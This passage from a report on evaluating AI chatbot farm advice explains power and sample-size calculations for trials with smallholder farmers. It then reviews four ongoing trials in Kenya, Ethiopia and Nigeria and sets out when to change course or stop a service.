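The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the power. If yields vary by 50% of their average, which is plausible for small farms, then detecting a 4% gain takes 2 × 7.85 × (50/4)², or about 2,450 farmers per group.

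For the share of farmers who take up a practice, the formula is

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the share without the system and *p*₂ the share with it. Detecting a rise from 30% to 37% takes 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.233) / 0.0049, or about 710 farmers per group.

A trial that is too small can miss a real gain or exaggerate it. With 500 farmers per group, the trial has only about a 24% chance of detecting a real 4% gain. The estimate must exceed 6.2% to be statistically significant, so a trial that did detect the gain would exaggerate it by at least half. We should expect noisy yields like Avaaj Otalo's from a trial of modest size.

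Low use also makes effects harder to detect. Only 17% of the patients who were offered the hospital chatbot used it. If it had no effect on the others, it lowered the prescription rate among its users by about 27 percentage points (4.6/0.17), but the trial had to detect the average effect of 4.6 points across everyone offered it. Halving an effect quadruples the sample needed, so if only 17% of farmers open an app, a trial needs about 35 times as many farmers (1/0.17²) as it would if they all opened it.

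Researchers also have to allow for villages. They usually assign whole villages to a service so that neighbours don't pass the advice to the control group, but farmers in the same village share soil, rain and prices, so ten of them provide less information than ten farmers from different places. The sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (farmers per village − 1) × *ρ*

where *ρ* measures how alike neighbours are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). With five farmers per village and a *ρ* of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, and the trial of yields needs about 3,430 farmers per group.

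Trials of this size are possible. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested phone advice with 13,675 rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha. The advice significantly improved their knowledge and use of recommended practices. The study used satellite data as well as surveys, which can lower the cost of measuring so many fields.

### The trials now running

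Researchers have started at least four trials of AI farm advice in Africa, and none of them seems to have published results yet.

| Trial | Groups | Size | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer.Chat, Kenya | Chatbot, motivational video, both, neither | 600 villages, 3,000 farmers | November 2025 to December 2026; trial ends March 2027 |
| Farmer.Chat, Ethiopia | Training for extension agents, the same plus encouragement to sign up farmers, neither | 317 kebeles (the smallest administrative units), 2,600 farmers | June 2026 to December 2027 |
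| Risk advice, Nigeria | Four versions of a chatbot service | 240 villages, 1,680 households | Started June 2026; trial ends December 2027 |
| Advice and coordination, Kenya | Chatbot for farmers and local suppliers, usual practice | Pilot, assigned by supplier | February 2026 to January 2027 |

*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes the Kenyan trial of Farmer.Chat, which is in Nakuru County and was registered before the chatbot reached the villages. In half of the villages, the team installs the chatbot on farmers' phones and advises the farmers on how to ask questions. In half of the villages with the chatbot and half of those without it, farmers see a short video about a local farmer that is meant to raise their ambitions. The main outcomes are use of extension services, knowledge and adoption of good practices, and farmers' ability to make decisions.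 Harvests, income and food security are secondary outcomes.

This should measure the effect on farmers' practices well. If *ρ* is 0.1, comparing the 1,500 farmers who get the chatbot with the 1,500 who don't could reliably detect a rise in adoption from 30% to about 36%. For yields, it could detect a gain of about 6% but would probably miss a gain of 4%. If the chatbot works only alongside the video, that would suggest that farmers lacked motivation as well as information, though this interaction is hard to detect.

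In April 2026, the researchers added two smaller experiments within the villages that have the chatbot. In 100 of these villages, Digital Green will sign up more farmers, and in another 100, farmers will meet to compare experiences and give feedback. If use rises after the meetings, developers will know a cheap way to keep people interested. Anyone can download Farmer.Chat, so if many farmers in the control villages do, the trial will underestimate the chatbot's effect.

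The Ethiopian trial could show whether a chatbot should serve farmers directly or the agents who advise them. The trial, described in *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate and colleagues, 2026), divides the kebeles into 105 without the service, 106 where agents learn to use it, and 106 where agents also encourage farmers to install it. The main outcomes are chatbot use, knowledge, confidence, adoption of better practices, and productivity. If farmers do just as well when only their agent has the chatbot, a developer could train a few hundred agents instead of trying to reach every farmer, including those without a smartphone.

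The trial is unlikely to settle whether farmers earn more. According to its registration, it can detect an increase in revenue of about 21%, or 0.18 standard deviations. Those figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 118% of average revenue, far more than the 50% in the example above. With that much variation, detecting a 4% gain would take more than 13,000 farmers per group, even before accounting for the clustering of farmers within villages.

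According to the registration, the trial can also detect a rise of 3.5 percentage points, or 0.17 standard deviations, in the use of chemical fertiliser from a baseline of 45%. But for a yes-or-no practice, 0.17 standard deviations would be about 8.5 points. Unless the researchers measure fertiliser use differently, such as by the share of land it covers, the trial is less sensitive than the registration suggests.

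The Nigerian trial described in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) is testing how a chatbot should present risk to farmers. One group gets a fertiliser recommendation with a single expected return. A second gets a range of returns under different weather and prices. A third also watches a video about risk, while a fourth plays a game in which farmers choose how much to invest, see what they earn, and learn to ask the chatbot about the odds. The main outcomes include spending on fertiliser, trust, yields and income after costs. Because every farmer gets a chatbot, the trial can't show whether AI advice is better than none.

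This directly tests the advice to give users the chances and let them choose. If seeing the range of returns changes what farmers spend only when they also play the game, then a chatbot needs to teach people to use probabilities as well as state them. With 420 households in each group, the trial could reliably detect only yield differences of about 12% or more, again assuming a *ρ* of 0.1. The gap between the two kinds of price advice in the earlier Nigerian trial was about 8%, so a real benefit of that size could easily go undetected.

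J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes the other Kenyan project, a pilot with local suppliers who sell inputs, advise farmers and help them reach buyers. Farmers and suppliers use a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions and sends suppliers notifications and summaries to show them what farmers need. The control group carries on as usual. If the pilot shows a benefit, it won't be clear whether the advice or the coordination caused it, but the full trial will add a group that gets only the advice. If that group gains little and the group that gets both advice and coordination gains a lot, the developer should put more effort into getting the right fertiliser to the right village and less into answering questions.

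One partner in that pilot, OCP Kenya, belongs to a company that makes fertiliser, and the chatbot advises farmers on which fertiliser to use and how much. The researchers could usefully report how often it recommends OCP's products and whether farmers' profits rise along with their purchases.

None of these trials compares a chatbot with ordinary text messages. The Center for Global Development points out that the alternative to an AI product may be a simpler chatbot, a person or a sheet of paper rather than nothing. A chatbot that helps people more than no service would may still be worse value than a well-timed text that costs one cent.

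### When to change course or stop

Trials are most useful when the developer decides beforehand what to do in response to each possible result. When a result is disappointing, the reason matters as much as the result.

| Result | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers install the chatbot but rarely return | It doesn't help with a decision they face, or data costs too much | Give some users free data; if they still don't return, choose another decision |
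| They use it but know no more than the control group | They already knew the answers, or didn't understand them | Test whether they understand; if they do, choose another decision |
| They learn something but do nothing differently | They can't afford to act, can't get the inputs, or see no benefit | Change the advice, or find a partner who can supply what is missing |
| They change their practices and don't gain | The advice doesn't pay there | Withdraw it and test alternatives on local plots |
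| Some users lose money | They follow bad advice, or pick badly from several suggestions | Stop serving that group until the cause is clear |

It is time to stop a service when even the top of the confidence interval for its benefit wouldn't cover its cost. Data on practices can sometimes show this when data on harvests can't. Suppose the Kenyan trial of Farmer.Chat finds no effect on yields. The confidence interval would still run from about −4% to +4%. If a farmer's harvest is worth $500, the service might still be worth as much as $21 a year, and nobody would close a service that costs $2 on that evidence.

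But suppose the trial also finds no effect on the one practice the service promotes, and the interval for that effect has an upper end of about 4 percentage points. If field trials show that the practice is worth $40 a year to a farmer who takes it up, the service can be worth at most about $1.60 per farmer, which is less than it costs. This calculation works only if the practice is the main way the service could help. Farmer.Chat answers questions on dozens of subjects, so it would be hard to rule out every benefit. A service built around one or two decisions is easier to judge and to close if it fails.

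Evaluators disagree about when to run the expensive trial. Abrol and colleagues advise funders not to demand one until a product has done well at the earlier levels. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* recommends running one soon after the basic checks, using quick A/B tests as the product changes, and repeating the trial once the product has changed enough. For a farm adviser whose trial would need thousands of farmers and two seasons, Abrol and colleagues' order seems safer, provided the team has already tested whether a lack of information is what holds farmers back. A team that skipped that test could spend a year improving sign-ups for advice that farmers can't use.

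Newer language models will be available by the time any of these trials ends. The Center for Global Development recommends testing a single frozen version, or only a few, and recording which version each person used. If a trial has a bad result because the old model gave wrong answers, that result may not apply to newer models. But if farmers understood correct advice and couldn't afford the fertiliser, a newer model won't change that.
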